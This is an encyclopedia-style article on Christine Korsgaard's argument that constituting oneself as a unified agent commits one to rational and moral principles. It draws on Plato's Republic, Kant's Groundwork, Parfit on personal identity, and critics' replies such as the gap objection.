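# Self-constitution: whether becoming a unified agent limits what one can aim at

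## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Self-constitution is the idea that a person makes herself into a single agent by the way she chooses among her conflicting desires. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who traces the idea to Plato and Immanuel Kant, gave it its name and, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), its fullest defence. She argues that only principles of a certain kind can unify a person whose desires conflict, and that these include the principles of morality. If she is right, anyone who acts is answerable to those principles, and being an agent therefore limits what one can aim at.

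In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008), first published in 1999, Korsgaard argues that an action comes from the person as a whole. She asks how actions would differ from blushes and twitches if they were only the outcome of a contest between inner forces. For example, a woman wakes early wanting both to go for a run and to stay in bed, and she gets up and runs. If the stronger desire simply moved her legs, the run happened in her, much as a spasm might, and it is hard to see what part she played. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) contrasts walking, which comes from you, with a twitch, which comes from the muscle, and a slip, which comes from the ice.

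Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a long critical review of Korsgaard's book, quotes the key passage on what it would take for the run to come from the whole woman. Someone with two incompatible desires has some principle that favours one of them, and she chooses by it. Because she regards the principle as expressing herself, she does not merely watch the two desires fight it out. If she did not regard it that way, the principle would be a third force in her that happened to favour the run, and she would be only a spectator.

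### Ends, incentives, maxims and principles

An *end* is what someone acts for, which in the runner's case is health. A *final end* is one she wants for its own sake, so health is not a final end if she wants it only so that she can go on working. Wanting an end differs from willing it. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) describes willing an end as setting oneself to bring it about, which includes setting oneself to take the means. Many people spend years wanting to be healthy without willing it in this sense.

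An *incentive* is a desire or impulse that inclines someone toward an action without settling what she does. The pull of the run and the pull of the bed are both incentives. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition disagree about how close an incentive is to a reason. Pendlebury (2025) reports critics' complaint that the image of stepping back from one's desires makes those desires look like alien impulses, unfit to serve even as candidate reasons, though many of these critics doubt that Korsgaard means it that way. On either view, having an incentive does not settle what to do.

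A *maxim* is the principle on which someone acts. It has the form "I will do this act for the sake of that end", as in Korsgaard's example, "I will exercise in order to be healthy". The maxim includes both the act and the end because, on her account, a person chooses the two together. In *Constitutivism and the virtues* (2019), Korsgaard points out that Kant sometimes uses the word to include the person's grounds for adopting the act and the end as well. When he has people test whether their maxims could be universal laws, he means only the act and the end.

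A *principle of choice* is the rule by which someone decides which of her incentives to act on. The runner's might be "I keep to my training plan unless I am ill". She can have this principle without having put it into words.

Three requirements on maxims and choices now need separating, since the argument moves from one to the next.

The *hypothetical imperative* is the requirement to take the means to the ends one wills. One instance is "If you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise." Korsgaard notes that the general requirement is not itself hypothetical, because it applies to every rational being whatever her ends are. It allows people to give up an end, so someone who finds exercise so repugnant that she gives up on health altogether has not violated it.

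The *categorical imperative*, in Korsgaard's narrow use, is the requirement to act only on maxims that one can will as universal laws. Garnett explains that anyone who acts on a maxim treats the act as worth doing for a certain end in her circumstances. Willing the maxim universally means accepting that the act is worth doing for that end in all relevantly similar circumstances. So if the runner regards health as a good enough reason to run this Saturday, she has to regard it as one next Saturday too, unless something relevant has changed, such as a sprained ankle. Understood this way, the categorical imperative is a requirement to act on what one takes to be reasons, and it has no moral content yet.

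The *moral law*, in Korsgaard's use, is stronger than the narrow requirement. As Garnett reports her definition, it permits a maxim only if all rational beings could act on it together and their cooperation would still work. A man might borrow money on a promise he does not intend to keep, and be prepared to do the same whenever he runs short. On Garnett's explanation, he can meet the narrow requirement because he treats like cases alike. But the moral law permits his maxim only if everyone could act on it and the practice of lending would still work.

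### Constitutive standards

Korsgaard holds that these requirements are *constitutive standards* of agency, meaning standards that a thing must meet, at least in part, to be the kind of thing it is. Her usual example is a house, which is something with walls and a roof that gives shelter from the weather. Anyone who sets out to build a house is therefore trying to build something that gives shelter. If the roof leaks, she has failed by the standard of her own activity, not by some further rule. Being fashionable is not a constitutive standard of houses, because a builder can ignore fashion completely and still be building a house. Since a constitutive standard need only be met in part, a leaky house is still a house, and a structure stops being one only when it gives no shelter at all.

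Korsgaard distinguishes two conditions that a standard may satisfy. Under the "constitution requirement", an object must meet the standard to some extent to be the kind of object it is. Under the "self-constitution requirement", the object makes itself into that kind of object by meeting the standard. On her view, the standards for houses satisfy only the first condition, since somebody else builds the house, but the standards for agents satisfy both, because an agent makes herself an agent, and the particular agent she is, by choosing as those standards require.

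*Constitutivism* is a family of views that derive norms of reason or morality from what it is to be an agent or to act. *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy* (Baiasu 2016) describes constitutivists as trying to justify substantial standards by showing that they are constitutive of practical reason. Korsgaard's version is among the most ambitious because she wants to derive morality itself from agency.

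### The argument step by step

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. To act is to be the cause of one's own movement. Garnett gives Korsgaard's fuller formula, that to act is to constitute oneself as the cause of some end. She reads two demands out of it. The agent has to be a *cause*, so she must take effective means, and this is the source of the hypothetical imperative. The cause also has to be *herself*, rather than forces at work within her.

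2. An agent with conflicting incentives must therefore unify them. Korsgaard thinks other animals are largely spared this task. An animal perceives things as food to eat or as danger to flee, and its instincts supply the response. Human beings are aware that a perception or a desire is inclining them to do something, and so they can ask whether to go along with it. Once they ask, their possible responses lie in front of them as a mere heap, and they have to put themselves back together.

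3. Unity needs a principle of choice. The agent must have some way of deciding among her incentives, and she must identify with it, since otherwise it is one more force in the heap.

4. The principle must be universal. The alternative is *particularistic willing*, which means willing an act for this occasion only, with no commitment about similar cases. Korsgaard has a separate argument that nobody can will in this way and remain distinct from her impulses. If it works, every agent is subject to the categorical imperative in the narrow sense.

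5. Universality leads to the moral law. An agent who chooses by laws of her own must, on this step, choose by laws that could hold for all rational beings together. Korsgaard describes it as the link between autonomy and morality, and as the thing that Kant still had to prove. He needed to show that the principles a person ought to treat as laws are those she would take to be laws for anyone in her circumstances.

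6. Anyone who acts is already committed to all this. Choosing not to act is itself a kind of action, so nobody who makes choices can decline to be an agent. Whether this gives the standards any real authority has been in dispute since 2006.

Because of the last step, Garnett compares the argument to one that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined, which was so powerful that anyone who refused its conclusion would die. In the limiting case of Korsgaard's argument, however, no agent ever forms, so there is nobody to choose irrationally and then vanish.

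Kant himself did not accept the whole argument. According to Korsgaard, he thought that the hypothetical imperative binds people through their desires, and that the categorical imperative therefore needs a special justification. She argues that both imperatives come from the nature of action, so anyone who doubts one has equal reason to doubt the other. As late as *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant still allowed that a being could reason flawlessly about how to satisfy its inclinations without ever suspecting that there was a moral law.

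### How much the conclusion would limit

The claim that "agency limits what one can aim at" could mean several things, some much stronger than others. A being of the kind Kant imagined helps show what is at stake. Suppose a woman has exactly one final end, collecting stamps. She eats, works and sees friends only so far as this helps her collection.

The weakest claim is that agency limits the form of an agent's principles. A stamp collector must take the means to her end, so she has to keep her albums dry and save for the auctions. She must also treat like cases alike. If she trades away a duplicate today because the trade fills a gap in the collection, she has to count that fact in favour of the same trade tomorrow. But neither requirement limits which ends she can have. She could even adopt the principle of stealing stamps whenever she is sure of getting away with it, and apply it without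 exception.

A stronger claim is that agency excludes some ends. If the moral law applies to her, she may act only on maxims that others could act on alongside her in a workable system. This rules out stealing from other collectors as a means. It also rules out any version of her end that leaves no room for other people's claims, such as owning every stamp in the world by whatever methods it takes. She could still collect stamps, and even keep them as her only final end, as long as she left other people able to pursue their own ends.

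The strongest claim is that agency requires particular ends. If, for example, every agent had to care to some degree about the welfare of others, the collector would need a second final end, and a fully successful agent could not live her life as described. She would have to help others in some cases where her collection gained nothing, so helping a neighbour who might leave her an album would not be enough.

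Korsgaard distinguishes two senses of universality that show how one might derive requirements from exclusions. A principle may be universal because it *could* be a law for all rational beings, which makes acting on it permissible, or because it *must* be a law for them, which we discover when we learn that failing to act on it is impermissible. If someone has to say something and may not lie, she must tell the truth. By the same reasoning, if nobody may act on a maxim of never helping anyone, everyone must sometimes help. The first four steps of the chain establish only the limit on form, and anything stronger has to depend on the fifth.

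### Consistency and content

Many philosophers separate two kinds of rational requirement: *structural* requirements, which concern how a person's attitudes fit together, and *substantive* requirements, which concern what she should believe or aim at. Korsgaard's main example of a philosopher who separates them is John Broome. On Broome's account, a person ought not to will an end, believe that a certain means is necessary and yet not intend to take it. She can resolve this conflict by taking the means or by giving up the end. Either response satisfies the requirement, and if the end was bad, she may have had no substantive reason to take the means.

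The stamp collector who steals on principle can satisfy every requirement of this structural kind. Her beliefs are consistent, her means suit her end, and she makes no exceptions. If she acts wrongly, the fault lies in what she aims at or in what she is willing to do for it. Korsgaard tries to derive limits on aims and means from structural requirements alone. She starts with how an agent's incentives and choices must fit together and ends with which maxims the agent may act on.

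Korsgaard would not put her starting point in Broome's terms, because she thinks that rules about combinations of attitudes don't help someone who is trying to work out what to do next. She compares them to a badly written recipe. In an ordinary recipe, the cook fries the tomatoes and mushrooms and then adds salt. A chef who thought like Broome would worry that the cook had put in olives by mistake, and so could say only that she should either add salt or have put in olives. For Korsgaard, rational principles guide a person as she deliberates, and her reasons are the considerations she picks out by applying them. On this view, no separate set of substantive reasons exists before anyone deliberates, so there is none for the principles of unity to match or fail to match.

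## Plato's city and Kant's free will as sources of the argument

Korsgaard builds her argument from two older ones. Plato argues in the *Republic* that a soul at war with itself cannot act, and Kant argues in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a free will must have a law of its own.

### The gang of thieves

In the first book of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus tells Socrates that the best life is an unjust one, and that the more unjust it is, the better. The law punishes pickpockets, he says, but everyone envies the tyrant who enslaves a whole city. Socrates asks whether a state, an army or a band of robbers and thieves "could act at all if they injured one another", and Thrasymachus admits that they could not. Thieves who cheat each other over the loot, or inform on each other, cannot rob anybody. Socrates then gets him to agree that injustice has the same effect wherever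 it occurs. Inside a single person it produces a kind of civil war, so a completely unjust person can accomplish nothing.

Korsgaard discusses this exchange in her 1999 paper, which also appeared in Spanish as *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant* (2022). She admits that the conclusion seems to contradict the facts, since unjust people appear to get things done all the time. The example is also limited because the thieves need justice only among themselves and can still rob travellers. If a single person is like the gang, the parts of her soul must deal justly with each other, but this does not yet show how she must treat other people.

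### The city and the soul

Plato's brothers Glaucon and Adeimantus ask Socrates to explain what justice is and what it does to the soul. He looks for it first in a city, where it should be larger and easier to see. His ideal city has three classes. Rulers make the laws, auxiliaries enforce them and defend the city, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants supply what everyone needs. The rulers govern for the good of the whole city rather than for their own.

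Socrates then finds three matching parts in the soul. A thirsty man can want to drink and at the same time refuse because he judges that the drink will harm him, so he must have at least two parts, appetite and reason. The third part is spirit, the source of anger and indignation. Socrates illustrates it with Leontius, who longed to look at some corpses and was so disgusted with himself that he scolded his own eyes. Reason has the rulers' task of directing things for the good of the whole person.

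On Korsgaard's reading, these parts correspond to three stages of an action. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. These stages occur even when the parts don't conflict. A thirsty woman who has no reason to refuse a drink still assents to her thirst, as if answering a question, rather than simply giving way to it. A city acts in the same way when its people ask for a road, its rulers agree, and its officials have it built.

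Socrates oddly defines justice as doing one's own work and not meddling in anyone else's. Korsgaard takes this to be about roles in making decisions, though it sounds like a rule about the division of labour. Suppose a constitution requires a president to get the agreement of congress before going to war. If he goes to war without it, he has taken over a role that belongs to congress, which most people would call unjust. By assigning such roles, a constitution lets many people act as one agent. For example, when a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if the attacker was a soldier acting under its rulers' direction.

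Korsgaard also asks why anyone should accept what such procedures produce. She answers that people cannot act together unless they have some procedure and stand by its outcomes, and she thinks the same is true of the parts of a soul. Good results cannot be the whole explanation, because a jury's acquittal stands even if later evidence shows that the defendant was guilty.

### The Combat Model and the Constitutional Model

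Korsgaard calls this picture the *Constitutional Model*. She contrasts it with the *Combat Model*, in which reason and passion are two forces that fight for control of a person. In the abstract of the 2008 reprint, Korsgaard attributes the Combat Model to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, but she qualifies this in the paper itself. Hume described the combat between reason and passion as a commonplace and set out to refute it. But on her account he did not quite reject the model, since he argued only that reason is not a force and so has no part in the combat.

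Her main objection to the Combat Model is that it leaves out the person who acts. If that person chooses between reason and passion, they must be distinct from both, and it is unclear what they are or on what principle they could choose. They might compare the two and prefer reason because it is reliable and passion is blind, but making that comparison already means relying on reason over passion, so it becomes hard to see how they could ever choose passion. The model also makes good and bad action too much alike, because if passion overpowers people who act badly, then reason must overpower people who act well.

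On the Constitutional Model, a person identifies with her constitution, in which reason's role is to rule. An action is hers if it comes about in the way her constitution prescribes. The classicist Julia Annas and others pointed out to Korsgaard that the model fits the later books of the *Republic* badly. There Plato compares appetite to a many-headed beast, spirit to a lion and reason to a human being, which suggests that a person should identify with reason alone. Korsgaard agrees, and thinks the tension is in Plato's own text.

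Korsgaard denies that Hume's theory, in which passion sets our ends and reason finds the means, gives the agent a constitution. She argues that Hume does not really believe in a principle requiring people to take the means to their ends, and that without one the two functions never combine into a single system that produces actions. But a philosopher who accepted that principle and followed Hume on everything else could offer a constitution, although a thin one with no moral content. The case against the Combat Model therefore supports the claim that an agent needs some constitution more strongly than the claim that an agent needs Plato's.

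Taken literally, Plato's comparison also implies that an unjust person cannot act at all. Korsgaard deals with this by using Plato's ranking of defective constitutions, under which a bad person can still act.

### The opening argument of *Groundwork* III

Korsgaard also finds the Constitutional Model in Kant. An inclination comes to an agent as a proposal to do some act for the sake of a pleasant end. If pleasure were already a law for her, she would do the act. But a free agent has no law except the one she gives herself, so she must ask whether she can will the maxim of doing that act for that end as a law.

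Kant explains why a free agent needs a law at the start of the *Groundwork*'s third section. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard reconstructs his argument in five steps:

1. A rational will must act under the idea of freedom. It cannot regard anything outside itself as determining what it does.
2. The will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws. It must therefore have some law or principle by which it determines what to do.
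3. Given the first step, this law cannot come from outside the will. It must be the will's own law.
4. If no other law binds the will, then the only principles that can bind it are those that are laws because of their universal form.
5. The categorical imperative is the requirement to conform to principles of that kind. It is therefore the law of a free will.

Korsgaard supports the first step with a thought experiment. She asks us to imagine that an electronic device in your brain controls everything you think today, and that you know this. You decide to spend the morning working, then realise that the device must have produced the decision. So you rebel and go shopping, only to realise that the device must have produced that decision too. Trying to outguess the device will never help you decide what to do, so you have to ignore it and choose as if you were free. The example shows that people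 cannot deliberate while they treat their decision as already settled. It doesn't show that anyone is free, and Korsgaard agrees with Kant that we have no theoretical knowledge that we are.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Korsgaard calls the Content Argument. Kant had already given it in the second section of the *Groundwork*. Suppose God's command is the reason we ought to make only promises we intend to keep. The rule then applies only to those who must obey God's commands, much as "you ought to exercise" applies only to those who will to be healthy. A categorical imperative has to apply to every rational being, so its authority cannot depend on a further law in this way. It can only require us to follow principles that are laws in their own right. Kant thinks that once we set aside every special condition, only a principle's universal form could make it a law.

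### Why the two imperatives stand on the same footing

Kant said that this five-step argument was circular and that he had not yet explained why anyone takes an interest in morality. The Kant scholar H. J. Paton found the charge of circularity puzzling, because the premises do not mention morality. Korsgaard suggests that Kant was worried about motivation. He thought that a woman who wants to be healthy already has a motive to exercise, whereas a categorical imperative presupposes no desire that could move anyone to obey it.

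Korsgaard argues that Kant misunderstood the hypothetical imperative. If a woman had a duty to stay healthy, she would have a reason to exercise even if she cared nothing for her health. If she wants to be healthy, that desire only leads her to consider exercising. She has a reason to exercise once she wills to be healthy, and she keeps that reason for as long as she wills that end, even on mornings when the desire has faded.

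On this account, both the hypothetical and the categorical imperative follow from the fact that the will is a cause. Means are just the causes available to an agent, so anyone who sets herself to bring about an end must take the means to it. And because causes operate according to laws, she must also act on a law. Korsgaard thinks Kant missed this parallel because he compared a complete moral rule with only the clause "you ought to exercise", which depends on a person's end. In her view, he should have used the full sentence, "if you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise", which applies to everyone with a body like ours. Thomas Hill argues instead that the general requirement to take the means to one's ends is itself hypothetical, because it prescribes nothing specific until we know a person's ends.

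Even if Korsgaard is right about this, the parallel shows only that an agent needs some law. Kant relies on the Content Argument to show which principles can serve as laws.

### The gap objection

In the *Groundwork*, Kant treats two requirements as if they were the same. The first is that a maxim must conform to universal law as such. The second is that one must act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to become a universal law. McCarty's *About the Groundwork* (2015) points out that Kant joins them in the book's first section with only the words "that is". Pendlebury's *The Will of All in Kant's Groundwork* (2024) observes that a paragraph break separates them in the second section. The philosopher Bruce Aune argued in 1979 that the second requirement does not follow from the first. Gaut and Kerstein's *The Derivation without the Gap* (1999) called this the received view.

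Aune asks how Kant arrived at his formula, while allowing that it may be able to guide action. This objection differs from an older one, usually associated with Hegel, that the formula is empty and cannot rule out any maxim. Allison (1996), in *On the presumed gap in the derivation of the categorical imperative*, thinks Kantians have answered Hegel fairly successfully.

Marina (1998), in *Kant's Derivation of the Formula of the Categorical Imperative*, sets out Aune's reasoning. For all Kant has shown, the only universal law that bears on a maxim might be that whenever one person acts on it, at least one other person must not. Someone who acted on the maxim could then be conforming to universal law, even though not everyone could do so. Aune also cites the philosopher W. D. Ross, who agreed that actions ought to conform to universally valid principles but rejected Kant's formula, seemingly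 without contradicting himself.

In *The formula of universal law*, Allen Wood stresses Kant's demand that a practical law be valid in the same form for all rational beings. As Marina reports, Wood objects that an agent can satisfy the universality Kant has established so far by adopting only policies that she thinks would be rational for anyone in similar circumstances. An egoist who lies to get out of trouble can easily do this, since he admits that lying often works and that other people in trouble would be rational to lie too. This weaker requirement excludes policies that do not achieve their aims, but it doesn't exclude any aims.

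Pendlebury traces the problem to two meanings of "universal". An imperative may be universal because it applies to people whatever their purposes are, or a maxim may be universal because everyone in similar circumstances acts on it. Kant needs to get from the first to the second. Pendlebury offers a rival principle that defers to an English writer, "do whatever Lytton Strachey would do in your situation". The principle is absurd, but it is universal in the first sense, and Kant has not yet given a reason to reject it. Kant's third section gives one, since a law that consists in copying Strachey comes from outside the will. The egoist is harder to exclude, because he can claim that his policy is his own.

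### Replies to the objection

Allison accepts that the *Groundwork* contains a gap, but he thinks Kant closes it in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) by adding a premise about freedom, that people can choose independently of all their desires and not merely choose the means to ends their desires have fixed. If so, the egoist's desire to escape trouble is not a sufficient reason for him to make escape his end. Only a principle valid for every rational being could give him a sufficient reason. He must therefore adopt his maxim at least partly because it conforms to such a principle, and Allison concludes that the maxim itself must be fit to serve as a universal law.

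Marina thinks Allison concedes too much. Kant held that freedom and an unconditional practical law each imply the other, so the premise about freedom is already part of the idea of a categorical imperative. She also thinks Wood's weaker requirement only looks unconditional, because it depends on a desire to satisfy one's desires and so binds only those who have that desire.

Korsgaard cannot easily use this second argument. If she is right about the hypothetical imperative, the requirement to choose effective means applies to all rational beings and does not depend on any desire, even a general desire to get what one wants. This view gives the hypothetical imperative the same standing as the categorical imperative, but it also makes the egoist's principle harder to dismiss as merely conditional.

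McCarty argues that the critics have misread Kant. They take "conformity to universal law" to mean obedience to particular laws that everyone ought to obey, and then object that Kant has not said what these laws are. McCarty compares the phrase to the rule of law. On this reading, Kant is asking whether a maxim could fit into a coherent system of laws for human conduct, much as scientists presuppose that nature is a coherent system of laws. The lying egoist might well fail this test, but someone who doubts that agency leads to morality can still ask why an agent must choose her principles with a common system in mind.

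Pendlebury also defends the structure of Kant's argument, while allowing that the universal law formula still has problems. He thinks Kant's basic idea is a union of wills in which everyone's ends fit together, and that the formula is a way of applying this idea to particular actions. Kant finds the idea in ordinary moral thinking and makes it explicit. This may rescue the *Groundwork*, but it is less useful to Korsgaard, because if Kant gets the content of morality from what people already think about right and wrong, he has not derived it from the bare idea of action.

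Korsgaard distinguishes principles that *could* be laws for all rational beings from principles that *must* be, and observes that Kant conflates the two. Once we have a test for which maxims are permissible, the distinction explains how the test can also produce duties, but it does not define "could be a law". The egoist's policy of lying when in trouble could be a law if this means only that it would be rational for each person in trouble to lie, but not if everyone has to be able to lie successfully at the same time, because people would stop believing each other.

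Plato does not fully explain a similar step. After Socrates defines justice as a harmony among the parts of the soul, he asks Glaucon whether a person with such a soul would embezzle deposits, rob temples, betray his friends or commit adultery. Glaucon is sure that he would not. Korsgaard finds Glaucon's readiness to agree alarming, and she prefers Kant's version because Kant at least tries to derive moral content from his formal principle. She believes his attempt can be defended, but she does not defend it in the 1999 paper and acknowledges that her argument there does not establish that we must act morally.

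## The first modern versions, from the unity of a person to the value of humanity, 1989–1999

Korsgaard first argued that acting requires unity in a reply to the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the unity of a person matters less than most people suppose. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) held that being the same person over time consists only in psychological and physical continuity. These continuities come in degrees, so a man of seventy may have little in common with the man of twenty who committed a crime. Parfit concluded that the older man may then deserve less punishment for the crime and be less bound by an old promise. He developed the view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the book that Korsgaard answers.

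Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, grants Parfit his metaphysics for the sake of argument. She asks what makes you one person now, setting aside what makes you the same person as you will be next year. You may be reading, tapping your foot and feeling thirsty, and you also have plans, loves and ambitions. Nothing in this list explains why all of it belongs to a single person. She answers that you are one person because you have to act, and gives two grounds, one from the body and one from deliberation.

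### One body and two hemispheres

An agent has only one body to act with, so she has to settle the conflicts among her motives somehow. Korsgaard illustrates this with "split-brain" patients, in whom surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the network of nerves between the brain's two hemispheres. In certain experiments the hemispheres work separately, and each seems wholly unaware of what the other is doing. Parfit had used such cases to argue against the idea that a single inner subject has all of a person's experiences. Korsgaard agrees, and compares the hemispheres to a married couple who share quarters and, with luck, communicate.

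She then imagines that the hemispheres disagree about what to do and that each sends its own orders to the limbs. The two halves of the body try to do different things, and neither hemisphere gets anything done. Something like this has happened to a man with a split brain, who tried to push his wife away with one hand while he reached out to embrace her with the other.

Outside the laboratory, people with split brains usually behave like anyone else. Korsgaard explains that their hemispheres communicate by other routes. If the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, the right hemisphere feels the tug and looks too. She concludes that the unity of consciousness is just the ability to coordinate activities such as looking, remembering and moving, and that this doesn't require a single inner subject.

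These cases show only that the hemispheres must stop obstructing each other, which they could do without sharing a principle. Suppose the left hemisphere wants to swim every day and the right wants to read. They could control the body on alternate days. The body would then do one thing at a time, and neither hemisphere would have to think the other's activity worth doing. Each might keep to the arrangement only to avoid paralysis, and break it as soon as it safely could. The tug on the neck requires even less, since the hemispheres coordinate without having agreed on anything.

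Korsgaard could reply that taking turns is itself a way of settling conflicts, and her comparison of a person to a state supports this reply. Parfit had compared persons to nations, but she prefers states because a nation is a group with a shared history, whereas a state exists only once its citizens have adopted procedures for resolving conflicts and planning together. On this view, a truce with reliable rules is already a small constitution. But then agency requires very little unity. Two gangs that use the same warehouse on alternate nights also have such a constitution, and it does not limit what either gang does there.

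### The standpoint of someone deciding

The second ground is an early form of Korsgaard's argument that a person deliberating between conflicting desires must regard her way of choosing as her own. Korsgaard allows that the person can treat a desire's strength as one of her reasons, but this is different from simply being moved by it.

Suppose the woman who is torn between running and staying in bed has made a truce with herself, agreeing to run on Mondays and sleep in on Tuesdays. On Monday morning she still has to decide whether to honour the truce. If she gets up because she agreed to, she is treating the agreement as a reason. The claim that an agent needs more than a truce therefore depends on deliberation, not on the shared body.

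It is less clear how much more she needs. In 1989 Korsgaard asks only for "some principle or way of choosing", and a way of choosing need not be a general law. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) argues that a person can commit herself to a future action without identifying with a principle at all. On Korsgaard's account, someone who forms an intention must identify with a principle that she expects will still guide her when the time comes to act.

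### One life to lead

A single body could still contain a series of agents, each unified only for a moment. Korsgaard answers that hardly anything people care about fits into a moment. Careers and friendships take years, and even exercising for one's health makes sense only for someone who expects to be around later. She says that you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead, which reverses the usual explanation.

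Korsgaard also rejects the question of why a present self should cooperate with future ones, because anyone who asks it assumes that the present self already has reasons of its own, separate from those of later selves. A woman training for a spring race has already identified with the person who will run it. Korsgaard points out that any action extends some way into the agent's future, but making a sandwich extends only a few minutes. To get unity across a whole life, Korsgaard has to add that people want long-term plans and relationships. Most people do, but someone who didn't would have much less reason to think of herself as one person across decades.

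Because this account relies on what people do, it gives special weight to changes people make in themselves. Philosophers of personal identity often tell stories in which a surgeon alters someone's memories or character. Korsgaard thinks these stories suggest a loss of identity partly because the change comes from outside. If a coward sincerely wants to be braver and takes a drug that makes him so, he can remain the same person even if he becomes very different. She also allows that the human body is the basic unit of agency only because of the technology we now have. Thomas Nagel imagined people copied into new matter every year after the age of thirty. Korsgaard would count each series of copies as one person, since it could carry out a single set of plans.

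Korsgaard defends all this with Kant's distinction between two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint we explain and predict actions, and from the practical standpoint we choose and justify them. She thinks the practical standpoint requires us to see ourselves as unified agents whatever the metaphysical facts turn out to be. Pomona College's *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999), a set of course notes, raises the worry that practical conclusions may presuppose theoretical ones. For example, a woman who saves for retirement seems to assume that she will be the one drawing the pension. Korsgaard replies that even if the woman knew this, she would still have to decide whether it gave her a reason to save.

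None of this limits what a person can aim at. A woman whose only final end is collecting stamps has one body, a long-term plan and a settled way of choosing, so by these tests she is as unified as anyone else.

### Why reflection demands reasons

Korsgaard tried to derive morality from agency in her Tanner Lectures at Cambridge in November 1992. She published a longer version as a book, *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), with comments from G. A. Cohen, Raymond Geuss, Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams.

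Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, asks what justifies the claims that morality makes on us. She wants an answer that would satisfy even a person from whom morality demands a great deal, perhaps her life. Explaining how people came to have moral beliefs would not answer the question, because someone might accept that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line and, for that reason, refuse to give up anything important for it.

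Korsgaard begins with the human capacity to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. A person who keeps reflecting can't go on to act until she answers that question. Korsgaard therefore takes "reason" to refer to a kind of success in reflection, so that a desire gives someone a reason if she can endorse acting on it when she thinks about it.

This leaves open how she should decide what to endorse. Korsgaard follows Kant in holding that a free will must have a law of its own, but says that this does not determine which law. Someone who treats every passing desire as a reason behaves like what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a "wanton", a being that doesn't care which of its desires moves it. But even she has a law, which is that the desire of the moment is a reason. An egoist's law covers the interests of her whole life, but only a law that covers every rational being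 is the moral law.

*Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* treats this as a damaging concession. If wantons and egoists already follow the categorical imperative in the narrow sense, then it describes what all agents do and can't be used to show that any of them are acting wrongly. Korsgaard does not need the narrow requirement to show this in the lectures, because she relies on a further argument about how people think of themselves. But the objection shows that if agency limits ends, the limit has to come from that further argument.

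### Practical identity

A *practical identity* is a description under which you value yourself and find your life and actions worthwhile. A person usually has many, such as being a mother, a friend, a member of a religion or a citizen of a country. According to Korsgaard, your reasons express these identities, and your obligations come from what they forbid. A psychiatrist who values herself as a psychiatrist will not reveal what her patients tell her. When someone says, "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", Korsgaard takes the remark almost literally. If he violates an identity that is central to him, he can no longer value himself under that description, which she calls being "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead".

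Korsgaard also connects this with unity. *Integrity* originally meant oneness, and we now use it for people who live up to their own standards. She thinks the two senses belong together, because living up to their own standards is what makes someone one person.

Cohen calls it a huge exaggeration to say that obligation always involves a threat to one's identity. In a passage that Downing quotes, he says that he could give nothing to dying people in distant countries, feel guilty about it and still be himself in every sense that matters. He might even think such selfishness typical of him. He adds that much of what he regards as wrong doesn't challenge his identity at all, which is a stronger claim than that an identity can survive some wrongdoing that conflicts with it. If Cohen is right, a person can be unified partly by his faults, and disunity doesn't explain what is wrong with those faults.

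Practical identities do not yet favour morality. Someone might think of herself above all as a member of what Kant called the Kingdom of Ends, the community of all rational beings, or mainly as a member of her family or nation, or as the guardian of her own interests. Korsgaard accepts that her account still contains "an element of relativism" at this stage.

### The regress to humanity

To remove the relativism, she asks why anyone should take a practical identity seriously. The stamp collector has a reason to go to an auction because she is a collector. If she asks why being a collector should matter, she can't answer by pointing to her collection.

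On Korsgaard's account, the collector needs some practical identity, because without one she would have no reasons, and a reflective being can't act without reasons. She has this need because she is human, that is, a reflective animal that must have a conception of itself in order to act. So if she goes on treating her collecting as a source of reasons, she must treat her humanity as a source of reasons too. She could give up stamps and find another identity, but she would still be human. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts must value her own humanity.

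Her example is a communitarian, someone who believes that people need ties to particular communities and traditions. When he argues for this, he appeals to what every human being needs. He therefore values himself as a human being as well as a member of his community. His particular ties keep their authority for him only if he endorses this more basic identity.

Korsgaard presents the argument as a new version of one that Kant gave for his Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. On her reading, Kant started from the idea that things have value for people because people care about them, and concluded that people must regard themselves as valuable too. In an earlier reconstruction of Kant's argument, Korsgaard had argued that the things we desire are good only because someone wants them, that satisfying a desire is good only if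 it contributes to happiness, and that a person's happiness is good only if that person has a good will. From this she inferred that the power of rational choice is the source of all value.

*Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* objects that even if the chain holds, it ends with a good will, which means choosing correctly, rather than with the mere power to choose. Someone who chooses badly has the same power, but their choices don't make anything good. The chain also doesn't show what choosing correctly involves. A religious believer could accept all its conditions and add that a good will is one that follows God's commands. The article even gives the example of a will that follows Emma Woodhouse, the Jane Austen heroine who directs her friend Harriet Smith's life.

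The version in *The Sources of Normativity* omits the premise about a good will, so the objection does not apply to it directly, but a similar difficulty remains. A man who prizes strength could value the human capacity for reflection only in people who use it to become strong. To rule this out, Korsgaard must show that he has to value the capacity itself, however people use it.

Korsgaard also has to show that a person must value his humanity and not merely depend on it. A stamp collector needs oxygen to value anything, but she need not value oxygen for its own sake. Korsgaard can reply that oxygen only keeps the collector alive, whereas her humanity explains why her identities give her reasons. But the collector might refuse to look for such an explanation and answer that caring about stamps is reason enough. The regress begins only if reflection requires the collector to give a further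 reason.

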